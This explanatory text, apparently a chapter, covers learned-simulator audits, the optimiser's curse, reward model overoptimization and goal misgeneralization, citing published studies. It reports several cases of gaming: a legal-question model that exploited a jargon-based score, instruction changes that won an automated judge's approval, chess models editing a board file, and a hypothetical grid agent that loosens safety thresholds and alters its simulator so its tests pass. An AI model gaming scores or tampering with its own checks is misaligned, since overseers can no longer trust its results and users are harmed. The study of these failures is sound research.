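Engineers can train a robot inside a learned simulator, a neural network that predicts the robot's next movement, then uses that prediction to make the next one. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examines one built for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The simulator's developers had released a 10,000-row recording of the robot walking for 200 seconds in a physics simulation. The robot trots on flat ground throughout and never falls.

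Singh rebuilt the simulator, trained several versions of it on this recording, and used the developers' code to train walking policies inside them. Singh then tested the policies in a separate physics model of the robot, built by hand in a program called MuJoCo. The developers' finished policy fell in only 1 of 80 episodes there, so it was possible to walk in that model. The table compares a policy trained in the developers' released simulator with policies from three of the rebuilt ones. The middle column gives each policy's score in the simulator where it was trained.

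| Simulator used for training | Score in the simulator | Episodes with a fall in the physics model |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' released simulator | 2.07 | 10% |
| First rebuilt simulator | 5.13 | 100% |
| Second rebuilt simulator | 3.95 | 100% |
| Third rebuilt simulator | 3.79 | 100% |

The policies with the highest scores in training were the ones that always fell. (The released simulator did worse in a later test with two policies, which fell in 37 per cent of episodes.)

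Part of each simulator has to predict when an episode ends in a fall, but it had no examples to learn from because the recording contained no falls. When the failed policies ran inside the rebuilt simulators, at most 0.2 per cent of 512 imagined episodes ended in a fall. Singh also gave the simulators the robot's true movements leading up to falls in the physics model, and they predicted at most 12 per cent of those falls. In training, a policy could therefore try movements that would topple the robot and receive almost no penalty. The failed policies' imagined states and commands were 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as those of the developers' policy.

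Ten thousand rows without a fall are weak evidence that falls are rare, because the rows are a fiftieth of a second apart and come from only ten episodes. By the exact formula behind the rule of three, ten independent episodes without a fall show only that the fall rate is below about 26 per cent per episode. That limit applies only to the skilled policy in the recording, not to whatever a new policy might try.

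The audit does not prove that the missing falls caused the failures. The developers' simulator also predicted none of its own policy's eight falls, yet that policy usually stayed upright. The recording was narrow in other ways too, with only 12.8 per cent of the speed and direction commands used in training close to a recorded one. The three rebuilt simulators also lacked a safeguard that penalises a policy for entering states where several predictors disagree. When Singh added it, one policy stood still and another fell in every episode.

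Broader data didn't solve the problem either. Singh generated 6 million steps in the physics model, partly from poor policies and random movement, and trained new simulators on them, but the policies trained in these simulators didn't walk. Singh attributes part of this to mistakes in scaling the data and too little training, so the result is little evidence for or against adding failures to the data. The audit also covers only one robot with one gait, used no real hardware, and has not been independently reproduced. It does show that a policy can do very well in a simulator that hardly ever predicts a fall, yet fall every time it runs outside that simulator.

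Someone could have noticed the gap before training. No row in the recording has a fall flag, and the column that should mark the end of an episode contains only zeros. A system can't learn to recognise an outcome from a column with only one value.

### Questions to put to any data set

The first step is to ask who might have removed the failures. An engineer may have deleted crashed runs because they looked corrupt, a surgeon with poor results may not have published them, and a robotics team may prefer to release a recording of its best controller. One can also compare the number of attempts with the number of records and ask what happened to any attempts that are missing.

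It also helps to ask the people who ran the old system how they stopped small problems from becoming large ones. They can usually list the alarms, locks, overrides and second opinions they relied on. If the new system will remove or bypass any of these, the old records can't show what will happen without them.

Some harm could not have appeared in the records. A hospital has no record of a patient who died at home without seeking treatment. A practice environment in which deleting a database destroys nothing can't record the damage the deletion would do in real use. Other gaps come from the way people enter data. In the pneumonia records, 91 per cent of patients had a heart rate of 0, which meant that nobody had measured it or that staff had assumed it was normal. Caruana and colleagues found that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, the range that includes nearly all healthy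 adults.

If nobody can answer these questions, the probability of the disaster is unknown, and entering it as zero in the cut-off formula would be a mistake. One can still calculate how rare the disaster would have to be for the plan to be worth choosing, and ask whether anyone has good reason to believe it is that rare. For Plan B, that means good reason to believe the loss happens on fewer than one day in 10,000.

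## Estimate how far the search will exploit the error, and whether a more capable system helps

A search that compares many candidates by an imperfect score tends to pick one whose score is too high. Suppose an analyst estimates the value of ten investments that are all worth nothing, and each estimate has an independent random error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates averages 1.5. With 100 investments the highest averages 2.5, and with 1,000 it averages 3.2. In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimiser's curse. It occurs even if no estimate is biased, because candidates whose errors raise their scores are more likely to come top.

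A winning score therefore deserves a discount. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give its size for the case where true values and errors are independent and both follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve:

expected true value = average true value + (score − average score) × *V* / (*V* + *E*).

Here *V* is the variance of the true values and *E* is the variance of the errors. If the two are equal, only half of a candidate's lead over the average is real. If the errors have nine times the variance, only a tenth of it is. But the expected true value still rises with the score. Under these assumptions, then, a harder search yields less than the scores suggest but never makes things worse, and disasters come from other kinds of error.

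### Four variants of Goodhart's law

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four variants in 2018. The optimiser's curse belongs to the regressional variant, in which the search partly selects for noise. Gao and colleagues explain the other three with the example of a reward model that scores written answers.

In extremal Goodhart, a relationship that holds in ordinary cases breaks down in extreme ones. Longer answers may have been better throughout the training data, so the reward model learns that longer is always better, and the optimiser keeps lengthening answers well past the length readers want. Gao and colleagues had seen optimised models do this in other experiments. In causal Goodhart, the rewarded feature is correlated with quality but doesn't cause it. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative.

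Adversarial Goodhart occurs when the optimised system manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that the trends they had measured might break down once models were strong enough to do it. The chess-playing models that edited the board file in 2025 come close to a real case.

How dangerous a stronger search is depends on the variant. Noise makes the gain smaller than expected. Extremal errors can turn the gain into a loss, and a test on ordinary answers won't reveal them because they appear only in extreme answers. Manipulation can make the score meaningless.

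### One bad candidate in a thousand

In a hypothetical example, an optimiser has 1,000 candidate plans. For 999 of them, the score equals the plan's true value, and these values are spread evenly from 0 to 10. The remaining plan scores 20 but is worth −100. The optimiser draws some plans at random, putting each one back before the next draw, and chooses the one with the highest score.

| Plans drawn | Chance of choosing the bad plan | Average score | Average true value |
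|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.2 | 8.0 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 10.9 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 16.3 | −59.6 |

The true average peaks at nine draws. From 46 draws onwards, the optimiser does worse than picking a plan at random, even though its average score keeps rising. Going from 10 draws to 100 improves the best sound plan only from about 9.1 to 9.9, and it can never exceed 10, but the optimiser becomes nearly ten times as likely to end up with the bad plan.

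Trial runs may not reveal any of this, because someone who ran the best-of-100 search ten times would have a 37 per cent chance of getting ten excellent plans. Checking the winning score would help more, since a plan that scores 20 when no other plan scores above 10 is either exceptionally good or wrongly scored.

If a fraction *p* of candidates would wrongly score higher than every sound one, a search over *n* candidates finds at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is roughly *np* when that product is small. Nobody knows *p*, and by the rule of three it could still be as high as 3/*N* if a test of *N* random candidates finds none of these. At that rate, a search over another *N* candidates has a 95 per cent chance of finding one, while a search over a hundredth as many has a 3 per cent chance. A test of 1,000 candidates is therefore decent evidence about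 a search that compares ten, but very poor evidence about one that compares 1,000.

Whether a stronger search is safer depends on where the error places the bad plan in the ranking. If the bad plan scored 9 instead of 20, a search of 100 draws would be safer than a shorter one. The chance of choosing the bad plan would be 0.1 per cent with one draw and 0.4 per cent with ten, but only about 3 in a million with 100, because some sound plan would almost certainly beat it.

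### Measurements on language models

Gao and colleagues measured the effect on models from the GPT-3 series, so their numbers are now mostly of historical interest. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the quantities they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its score as the truth. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on pairs of answers that the large one had labelled. They optimised a language model against these small reward models and tracked how the large one's score changed.

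They optimised in two ways. Best-of-*n* sampling generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score, as in the example of the plans. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model itself so that it earns higher scores. To put both on one scale, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the probabilities of the model's answers have moved from where they started. For best-of-*n* it is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. Writing *d* for its square root, they found that the true score *R*, measured from its starting level, closely followed

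*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*) for best-of-*n*, and

*R* = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*) for reinforcement learning.

*α* describes how fast the true score improves at first, and *β* how fast the errors take over. With best-of-*n*, the true score peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*), and the whole gain is lost by twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at *d* = *e*<sup>*α*/*β* − 1</sup>, and the gain is lost by about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. *β* shrank as the reward models grew. More training data generally helped too, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing.

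These curves change slowly as *n* grows. If *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.2, for example, best-of-*n* peaks at about 1,400 answers, and it takes about 200 billion to wipe out the gain. The imaginary plans went from excellent to terrible between 10 draws and 1,000. The difference arises because Gao and colleagues tracked the average quality of text, as judged by another model, and nothing in their experiment could register a loss like the plans' −100. Their formulas describe how an average declines, so they are little help in estimating the chance of a rare disaster.

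*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to training methods that use human preferences directly, without a separate reward model. The formula also fitted these methods well, with half the error of a simple quadratic curve, so the problem evidently persists without a separate reward model.

In a more recent experiment, the true reward never improved. *Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model, on yes-or-no legal questions. The training score counted citations, legal jargon and words, and ignored whether the answer was right. The true reward was 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. During training, the score rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward hovered around zero.

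The true reward stayed flat while the model's accuracy fell sharply. On 320 test questions, the model began with 50 per cent correct, the same as guessing, and ended with 7.2 per cent. It had mostly stopped answering, and the share of responses ending with a proper "Yes" or "No" fell from 90 to 10.9 per cent. Guessing and giving no answer both earn close to zero under this true reward, so a model could switch from one to the other with hardly any change in the figure. Someone reading the responses would have noticed the switch immediately.

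Sahoo and Shenk can't say whether the model learned to avoid committing itself. The score rewarded length up to about 308 words, but the model could write only 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) per response, so many responses may have been cut off before the final line. In either case, the optimiser was doing what the score rewarded. Sahoo and Shenk also trained only one model, once, with one set of weights in the score.

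Within the first tenth of training, accuracy on a separate set of 84 questions had already dropped from 50 to 33 per cent, while the logged KL divergence was still below 0.01. Wahi (2026) argues in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that distance from the starting point can't rank systems by how vulnerable they are, because a small change may land on an error while a large one may stay where the score is accurate. In a working system he describes, someone changed a model's written instructions, and the share of its explanations that an automated judge accepted rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent because the model had started using the judge's preferred vocabulary. The model was no more precise at its job of finding defects. The changed instructions also apply to every later answer, so one successful exploit can have widespread effects.

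### Heavy tails

How much a stronger search helps also depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Human height has a light tail, so if two strangers' heights add up to four metres, both are probably tall. Wealth has a heavy tail, so if they have ten billion pounds between them, one is almost certainly a billionaire and we learn little about the other's wealth.

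*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers a score that is the sum of a true value and an independent error. Suppose we accept only candidates above some score and keep raising the bar. If the error has a heavy tail and the true value a sufficiently lighter one, nearly all of a passing candidate's score eventually comes from a huge error, and its expected true value falls back to the average for candidates chosen at random. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic, which is too strong a word for this result, because the optimisation achieves nothing but doesn't leave people worse off than when they started.

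The same search can be safe if the error has light tails. Suppose the chance of a large error falls faster than any exponential curve, as it does for a normal distribution. If the true value has no upper limit and the error is again independent of it, the expected true value grows without limit as the required score rises.

When the error has heavy tails, a system can earn a very high score while hardly changing its behaviour. Suppose the starting system produces an error larger than *t* with probability 1/*t*³. If it now produces errors above 10,000 once in every 10,000 answers, its average score rises by more than 1, but its KL divergence from the starting system is only about 0.002. With an exponential tail, *e*<sup>−*t*</sup>, the same strategy would gain about 1 for a divergence of about 1. A penalty on distance from the starting behaviour, a common precaution, would therefore do little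 to discourage this strategy in the heavy-tailed case.

Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two public reward models gave to random text and to text from a chat model. Most of the distributions looked light-tailed, and one was ambiguous. They also searched for inputs with extreme scores and found none that would produce the heavy-tailed failure, though no search could cover the more than 10<sup>2000</sup> possible inputs. Their theorem therefore implied that stronger optimisation should have been safe in practice, but Gao and colleagues had found that it failed. Kwa and colleagues think this is most likely because the errors are not independent of the true value.

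They give an example of how the result can fail when the error depends on quality. True quality follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. Answers with quality between −1 and 1 get a random error with a standard deviation of 2, and all other answers get the correct score. The errors have light tails and average zero at every level of quality. An answer good enough to earn a score of 6 or more turns up about once in a billion tries, whereas an answer of quality 0 gets such a score about once in 740, through a lucky error. The highest scores therefore go almost entirely to mediocre answers.

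High stakes create a similar dependence. The error is the score minus the true value, so an outcome with an ordinary score and an enormous loss has an enormous error. Kwa and colleagues treat a light-tailed score as strong evidence of light-tailed error. They allow for an exception, where the true values and the errors both have heavy tails that cancel out in the score, but consider it unusual. This cancellation should be expected when a system can cause huge losses but is scored from 0 to 10, and a light-tailed score is then little evidence about the losses.

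### The case that capability makes it worse

A more capable system usually searches better, and the plans show that a better search can exploit the error further when the score is unchanged. Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt tested this in 2022 by giving flawed scores to simulated agents of varying capability. The more capable agents often earned higher scores but did worse on the true objective. In some settings, performance on the true objective fell abruptly once capability passed a threshold, so tests on a weaker version would have given no warning. The agents were simple by today's standards, so the experiments show that this can happen, but not how often it happens now.

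Pan and colleagues also sorted flawed scores into three types, which *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* lists as misweighting, ontological errors and scope errors. In misweighting, the score includes the right things but gives them the wrong importance. In an ontological error, it measures a different quantity, such as spending instead of illness. In a scope error, it covers too small an area or too short a time.

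*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that sufficiently capable systems will tend to cause catastrophes whenever they pursue a fixed score that depends only on outcomes. Its example is an imaginary agent that maintains a power grid's software. The agent is scored on the number of outages and on whether its code passes regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. Outages fall and every test succeeds, but the grid is now at risk of a catastrophic blackout. An agent that made random changes would be much less dangerous, because it would struggle to produce code that anyone accepted.

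The utility could forbid both tricks once somebody had thought of them. Marklund and colleagues claim that there are too many possible tricks to list, and they try to measure the problem by asking how much information about people's wishes a safe score must contain. Values in their model run from −1 to 1. They compare two baselines: the value people get from a system that knows nothing and does nothing much, and the lower value they get when a highly capable system pursues a goal chosen at random. A catastrophe is any result below a safety threshold somewhere between the two. Their main theorem states that a safe score needs at least

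*D* / *a*

bits of information. The quantity *a* concerns attainability. For each outcome, they take the average chance that a capable agent could bring it about, and *a* is the highest of these chances. It appears because describing one safe outcome is no use if the agent can't reach it, so the score must in effect identify a long list of alternatives. *D* is the KL divergence between two biased coins. One lands heads with a probability equal to the safety threshold, and the other with a probability equal to the value of pursuing a random goal, plus half its standard deviation.

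The result depends heavily on the inputs. With a threshold of 0.5, a second coin at 0.01 and an attainability of one in a million, *D* is 2.3 bits and the total is 2.3 million bits. That is less than 300 kilobytes, about the size of a small photograph. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive total for the grid by supposing that a single outcome might take terabytes to specify and that the score would need millions or billions of them. For *D* alone to reach a terabyte at the same threshold, the second coin's probability would have to begin with nearly five trillion zeros after the decimal point. A probability that small is conceivable if an outcome means a complete record of everything the agent will ever observe, because almost any random record would be gibberish. It is much less plausible if a short description can exclude most of the bad outcomes at once.

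They also prove that limited capability can be better than none. Their weaker agent chooses among the harmless default policies and moves away from them only as far as a given optimisation pressure allows. If the defaults differ in real value, some score and some level of pressure will beat the best default, however little information the score contains. They call this Goldilocks' law. The same thing happened at the railway junction, where the average human value rose under moderate pressure before it collapsed. The theorem doesn't identify the right pressure, and somebody with only the score couldn't find it, because the score rises both before and after human value peaks.

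Cross and colleagues prove a result about testing agents in finite cases, such as their junction example. If people regard no outcome as perfect, any test that tolerates even one wrong value can let through an agent whose favourite outcome is the worst one. If some outcomes are perfect, the test can be slightly less strict, because a catastrophic agent has to misjudge all of those as well.

When outcomes vary continuously, as positions and temperatures do, no error tolerance is strict enough to guarantee that an optimiser with unlimited power avoids the worst outcome. The proof starts from a correct set of values and adds a narrow spike at the worst outcome, just high enough to give that outcome the highest value. The optimiser will then always choose it, but if the spike is thin enough, a test that samples outcomes will almost never land on it.

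### The case that capability helps

More capable systems may understand better what people mean. An agent that knows a lot about power grids also knows that a utility counts outages because its customers want electricity. It seems odd that a machine could outwit engineers but not work out what they meant by a simple request. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gave a talk in 2024 on what she calls the myth of "dumb superintelligence".

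A system can understand a purpose without acting on it. If training rewards fewer outages however the system achieves them, a better understanding of the grid also makes it easier to find which thresholds to loosen. Knowing what people want helps only if training leads the system to use that knowledge. That may well happen, and capable models do often follow the evident purpose of a request. But it depends on which goal the system has learned, which we can't infer from its intelligence alone.

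Some experiments give reason for optimism. Gao and colleagues optimised language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. The true score peaked at nearly the same distance for both, although the researchers had expected the larger model to overshoot sooner. The gap between the true score and the reward model's score was also almost the same size. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. But two sizes of an old model are thin evidence, and neither result involved actions with serious consequences.

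The theorems are also weaker than they first appear. Marklund and colleagues assume that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about the next. They acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version in which outcomes fall into groups and all outcomes in a group have the same value. They argue that the groups would be about as hard to reach as single outcomes, so the total would remain huge. But the groups are still independent. Real preferences have far more structure, and text people have already written contains a lot of information about it. Marklund and colleagues also assume that what people value is unrelated to which results are attainable, and that the designers fix the score before the agent learns about its environment and never revise it.

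Cross and colleagues prove only that dangerous value functions exist, and they describe the one with the spike as "not particularly natural". Training tends to favour simple functions, and "the correct values, except that the worst outcome is the best" is not simple. They would like to calculate how probable such functions are, but the answer depends on the measure of simplicity, and nobody has a convincing way to choose one. The spike may also be very hard to find. A random search would need about a billion draws to hit a spike that covers a billionth of the possibilities, and a search that improves its answer in small steps could pass close to the spike without any sign of it.

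*The Hot Mess of AI*, a 2026 paper, questions whether the failures of capable systems are directed at any goal. It divides a model's error into a part that recurs on every attempt at a task and a part that varies between attempts. The larger the share that varies, the more incoherent it calls the failure. The paper argues that failures become more incoherent as models reason and act for longer. If so, we should expect failures that are more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

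The incoherent share of the error can rise even when both kinds of error fall. If the recurring error falls from 8 to 1 and the changing error from 4 to 2, the incoherent share doubles from a third to two-thirds. Incoherence also doesn't make a system safe to search with. The thousand plans were random draws, not attempts to exploit the score, and choosing the highest score was still enough to pick out the disastrous one. When a model's attempts vary more, the selection is made from a wider range of mistakes.

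### The assumptions that decide it

Much of the disagreement comes from using "capability" for both the strength of the search and the accuracy of the score. In the example of the plans, a system that draws ten times as many candidates needs a score with a tenth as many dangerous errors to keep the same chance of disaster. If a company replaces its model with a stronger one and keeps the old score, only the search has improved, and the pessimists' argument applies. If the stronger model also does the scoring, the outcome depends on whether the search or the score improves faster. The reward models of Gao and colleagues became harder to exploit as they grew, but those experiments couldn't detect errors too rare to affect an average.

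The arguments also rest on different assumptions about how errors are distributed. A capable learner has the advantage if people's preferences have enough structure for it to learn general rules from examples, because each correction then removes many related errors. If the errors are unrelated, each correction removes only one, and the stronger search will find another. Which case applies presumably varies between domains. Fixing one known error and checking whether similar errors elsewhere also disappear gives an estimate.

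Revising the score helps only if the revisions come in time. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same amount of reinforcement learning into *k* rounds, with a fresh reward model for each, would add *βd* log *k* to the true score. They assume that *α* and *β* stay the same across rounds and that the distances add up. The calculation suits a chatbot, whose bad answers people can collect and learn from, better than a power grid, where the first serious error may be the blackout. The larger and less reversible the loss, the less one can count on later corrections, and the more the case for a stronger system has to rest on evidence gathered before anyone uses it.

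## Test which goal the system has learned

A correct score doesn't determine which goal a system learns, because it only ranks acts in the cases that come up. If two goals lead to the same act in all of those cases, they get the same score, and more data of the same sort won't distinguish them.

Shah and colleagues (2022) illustrate this with an assistant that learns to book flights from the past choices of a traveller called Alice. It assumes that she scores each flight on its cost, its stops and whether it flies at night, and it looks for weights that explain her choices. Alice actually subtracts 1 point per unit of cost, 5 per stop and 3 for a night flight. The assistant happens to learn a rule that *adds* 1 point per unit of cost, subtracts 5 per stop and adds 2 for a night flight. The table applies both rules to the two choices in the assistant's training data.

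| Past choice | Flight | Alice's rule | Assistant's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Costs 7, non-stop, night (chosen) | −10 | 9 |
| First | Costs 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| First | Costs 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| Second | Costs 8, non-stop, night (chosen) | −11 | 10 |
| Second | Costs 5, one stop, night | −13 | 2 |
| Second | Costs 7, one stop, day | −12 | 2 |

Both rules pick the right flight both times. Suppose the assistant then chooses between two non-stop flights, one by day for 4 and one at night for 9. Alice's rule scores them −4 and −12, but the assistant's rule scores them 4 and 11, so it books the flight she likes less. A single choice between two non-stop flights would reveal the problem, but a thousand more choices like the first two, each with one non-stop flight at a similar price, would not.

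The same point follows from the rule for updating on evidence:

odds after the data = odds before × (chance of the data under goal 1 / chance of the data under goal 2).

When both goals recommend the same acts, the likelihood ratio is 1 in every case, so even a million cases leave the odds between the goals unchanged. Which goal the system learns then depends on the learning method. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expect the method to favour goals that depend on simpler features than the intended goal does, or that bring reward more often.

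### The skill carried over and the goal did not

Langosco and colleagues gave the first demonstrations of this failure in trained agents, and the best known uses a video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. A program generated levels that varied in other ways, so the agent had to learn to play rather than memorise a route. The researchers then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, usually straight past the coin.

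The agent seemed to have learned to go right, but "go to the wall" would explain the same behaviour. To find out which it was, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran through it every time.

They also looked at the agent's critic, a part that estimates how much reward is still to come and helps train the part that chooses moves. The critic gave its highest estimates to positions just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to those estimates. Anyone who inspected only the critic would have concluded that the agent was heading for the wall and been wrong about what it did next.

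Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and added a version with an invisible coin. Their agent earned nearly the same reward in that version, so it had probably been running into coins by accident. The original agent missed the coin slightly less often than an agent that ignored coins would have, so it may have been weakly attracted to them.

Langosco and colleagues found that the agent went for the coin far more often if just 2 per cent of its training levels had the coin in a random place. In the replication, spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough to teach the agent to go for the coin. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up named after the game, reports that an agent can learn the right goal without any reward information from the changed levels, but its agent kept learning on those levels.

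Shah and colleagues came across another case that nobody had designed, in the sphere-visiting agent that got stuck when they flipped its view. The correct order of the spheres changed every episode, and the agent gained reward for visiting the right sphere next and lost reward for visiting a wrong one. During training, a guide often visited the spheres in the correct order and sometimes disappeared partway through. The agent learned to follow the guide and remember the order.

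The researchers then swapped in a guide that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it just as skilfully, steering around the obstacles while it collected penalties. It scored far worse than an agent moving at random, which would usually have scored 0 or 1. Its past rewards were among its inputs, so it had the information it needed to stop following. But the guide had never been wrong in training, so following it had earned as much reward there as visiting the spheres in the right order.

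This test has to distinguish a wrong goal from a loss of skill. Langosco and colleagues did this formally in a small grid world by calculating whether an agent's path looked more like a route to some destination or the result of an arbitrary rule for moving. An agent that walked to the wrong square had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while one that got stuck had a probability of 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger worlds, so testers mostly have to judge by watching the agent.

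None of this shows how common the failure is. Shah and colleagues say that they designed many of their examples to produce it.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Systems that only predict or label things have the same problem. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data. One of their examples is an epidemic forecast. In a standard model, early cases grow at the rate *β* − 1/*D*, where *β* is the transmission rate and *D* is the number of days people stay infectious. Early case counts therefore determine the difference between *β* and 1/*D* but neither number on its own. The table shows two invented settings that fit the same early case counts.

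| Days infectious (*D*) | Transmission rate (*β*) | Early growth rate per day | Share of people infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.5% |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 30% |

A held-out sample of early cases can't favour either setting, although the second implies twenty times as many people ill at once.

The researchers found similar ambiguity in much larger models. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the random choices made during training. The copies averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images did little to predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

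Ten copies of a model that looks for diabetic eye disease also differed more on photographs from a type of camera not used in training than on the standard test. Language models that work out whom a pronoun refers to varied in accuracy only from 96.0 to 96.5 per cent, but varied much more in their tendency to link professions with one gender. The correlation between that tendency and the share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

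A fairly easy test is to retrain the system several times with different seeds and compare the copies on unusual cases. If they disagree, the training data don't determine how the system should behave there. Agreement proves much less, because every copy may have learned the same shortcut, as with the CoinRun agents, which ran past the coin whatever the seed.

### Training on the cases where the goals disagree

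Moving a few coins worked in CoinRun because somebody knew that the coin's position mattered. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tried to make the training process find such cases by itself.

A level is a single situation an agent can face. It is non-distinguishing if every best way of pursuing the proxy is also a best way of pursuing the true goal. It is distinguishing if some best way of pursuing the proxy falls more than an amount *C* short of the best possible result on the true goal. A *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift* occurs when distinguishing levels make up a share *α* of training and a larger share *β* of actual use, and all other levels are non-distinguishing. The worrying case is when *α* is close to 0 and *β* is close to 1.

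Ordinary training aims for the highest average result. Suppose results run from 0 to 1 and training may stop at any policy within *ε* of the best average. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average is at most *α* below the best. If *α* is no larger than *ε*, training may stop at this policy, which can then fall short by more than *βC* in use. For example, if *α* and *ε* are both 0.01, *C* is 0.9 and only distinguishing levels occur in use, an agent that was within 0.01 of the best average in training could fall short by more than 0.9. The theorem shows that training can produce such an agent, but not how likely that is.

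The proposed alternative uses regret, the gap between what a policy achieves on a level and the most any policy could achieve there. An adversary picks the levels where the current policy has the most regret, and the policy trains to reduce it. An agent that pursued the proxy would have high regret on distinguishing levels, so the adversary would pick more of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within *ε* of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within *ε* of the best result on any mix of the levels the adversary can choose.

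An adversary that looked only for low scores would not work. When the researchers tried this in one maze task, about 80 per cent of the levels it collected were unsolvable. Regret is zero in an unsolvable maze, because no other policy would have done better.

In practice, the most advanced method they tested, called ACCEL, repeats four steps:

1. It generates a batch of new levels, runs the current policy on them and estimates its regret on each.
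2. It keeps the levels with the highest regret in a store of 4,096.
3. It draws levels from the store, trains the policy on them and updates their regret estimates.
4. It makes small random changes to those levels, such as adding a wall, and stores the new versions on which the policy has high regret.

A simpler method, prioritised level replay, leaves out the fourth step.

The researchers compared both with ordinary training in three simulated mazes. In the first, a mouse looks for cheese that is nearly always in the top-left corner, so the proxy is going to the corner. In the second, the cheese usually sits on a dish, and the proxy is going to the dish. In the third, the mouse needs keys to open chests and earns reward only for opening them. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests. The distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent that had learned to collect keys would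 waste time collecting more than it needs. The share of distinguishing levels in training ranged from 1 in 10 down to 1 in 100,000.

With ordinary training, systems learned the wrong goal in the corner and chest tasks until about 1 level in 10 was distinguishing. In the dish task, 1 in 100 was enough. With either regret-based method, systems learned the right goal in the corner task at 1 in 100. ACCEL did well in all three tasks even at 1 in 100,000, but only when a program calculated the exact regret by solving each maze.

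Few real tasks come with such a program. The realistic version estimates regret by comparing the policy's current result with the best result any attempt has achieved on that level. In the chest task, agents rarely did well by luck when chests were scarce, so the best recorded result was too low and the regret looked small. With these estimates, ACCEL did worse there than ordinary training.

Training for longer had limited benefit. In the dish task, ordinary training gradually recovered when 1 level in 1,000 was a distinguishing level. When distinguishing levels were rarer, it still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most of the regret-based methods did after 200 million.

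If training contained no distinguishing levels, ACCEL succeeded only when its random changes could create some, for instance by moving the cheese. Someone still has to make sure that those changes can vary the relevant feature.

The method also assumes that the score is reliable in the rare cases, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge may not be true. An agent that lets both trains through the railway junction safely has a regret of 0.1 under the flawed score, so minimising regret would teach it to crash them. Anyone using the method therefore has to correct a faulty score first.

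### Building tests that separate the goals

The first task is to list rival goals that would have done well on the training data. It helps to look for what always accompanied success, as the wall accompanied the coin, what had to happen shortly before it, as with the keys, and what never varied. Shah and colleagues gave a language model ten worked dialogues about evaluating expressions, each with exactly two unknown variables that the model had to ask about. When they gave it 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was. The goal "ask at least one question before answering" had also fitted all ten examples.

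An assistant that writes software may have learned to write changes that reviewers approve, rather than changes that are useful. So far, useful changes may have been the easiest way to win approval.

Tests should also vary how long the system runs and how skilled it is. In another experiment, an agent had to collect apples and could pick up shields against monsters. It trained in episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were nearly always present. In episodes of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone.

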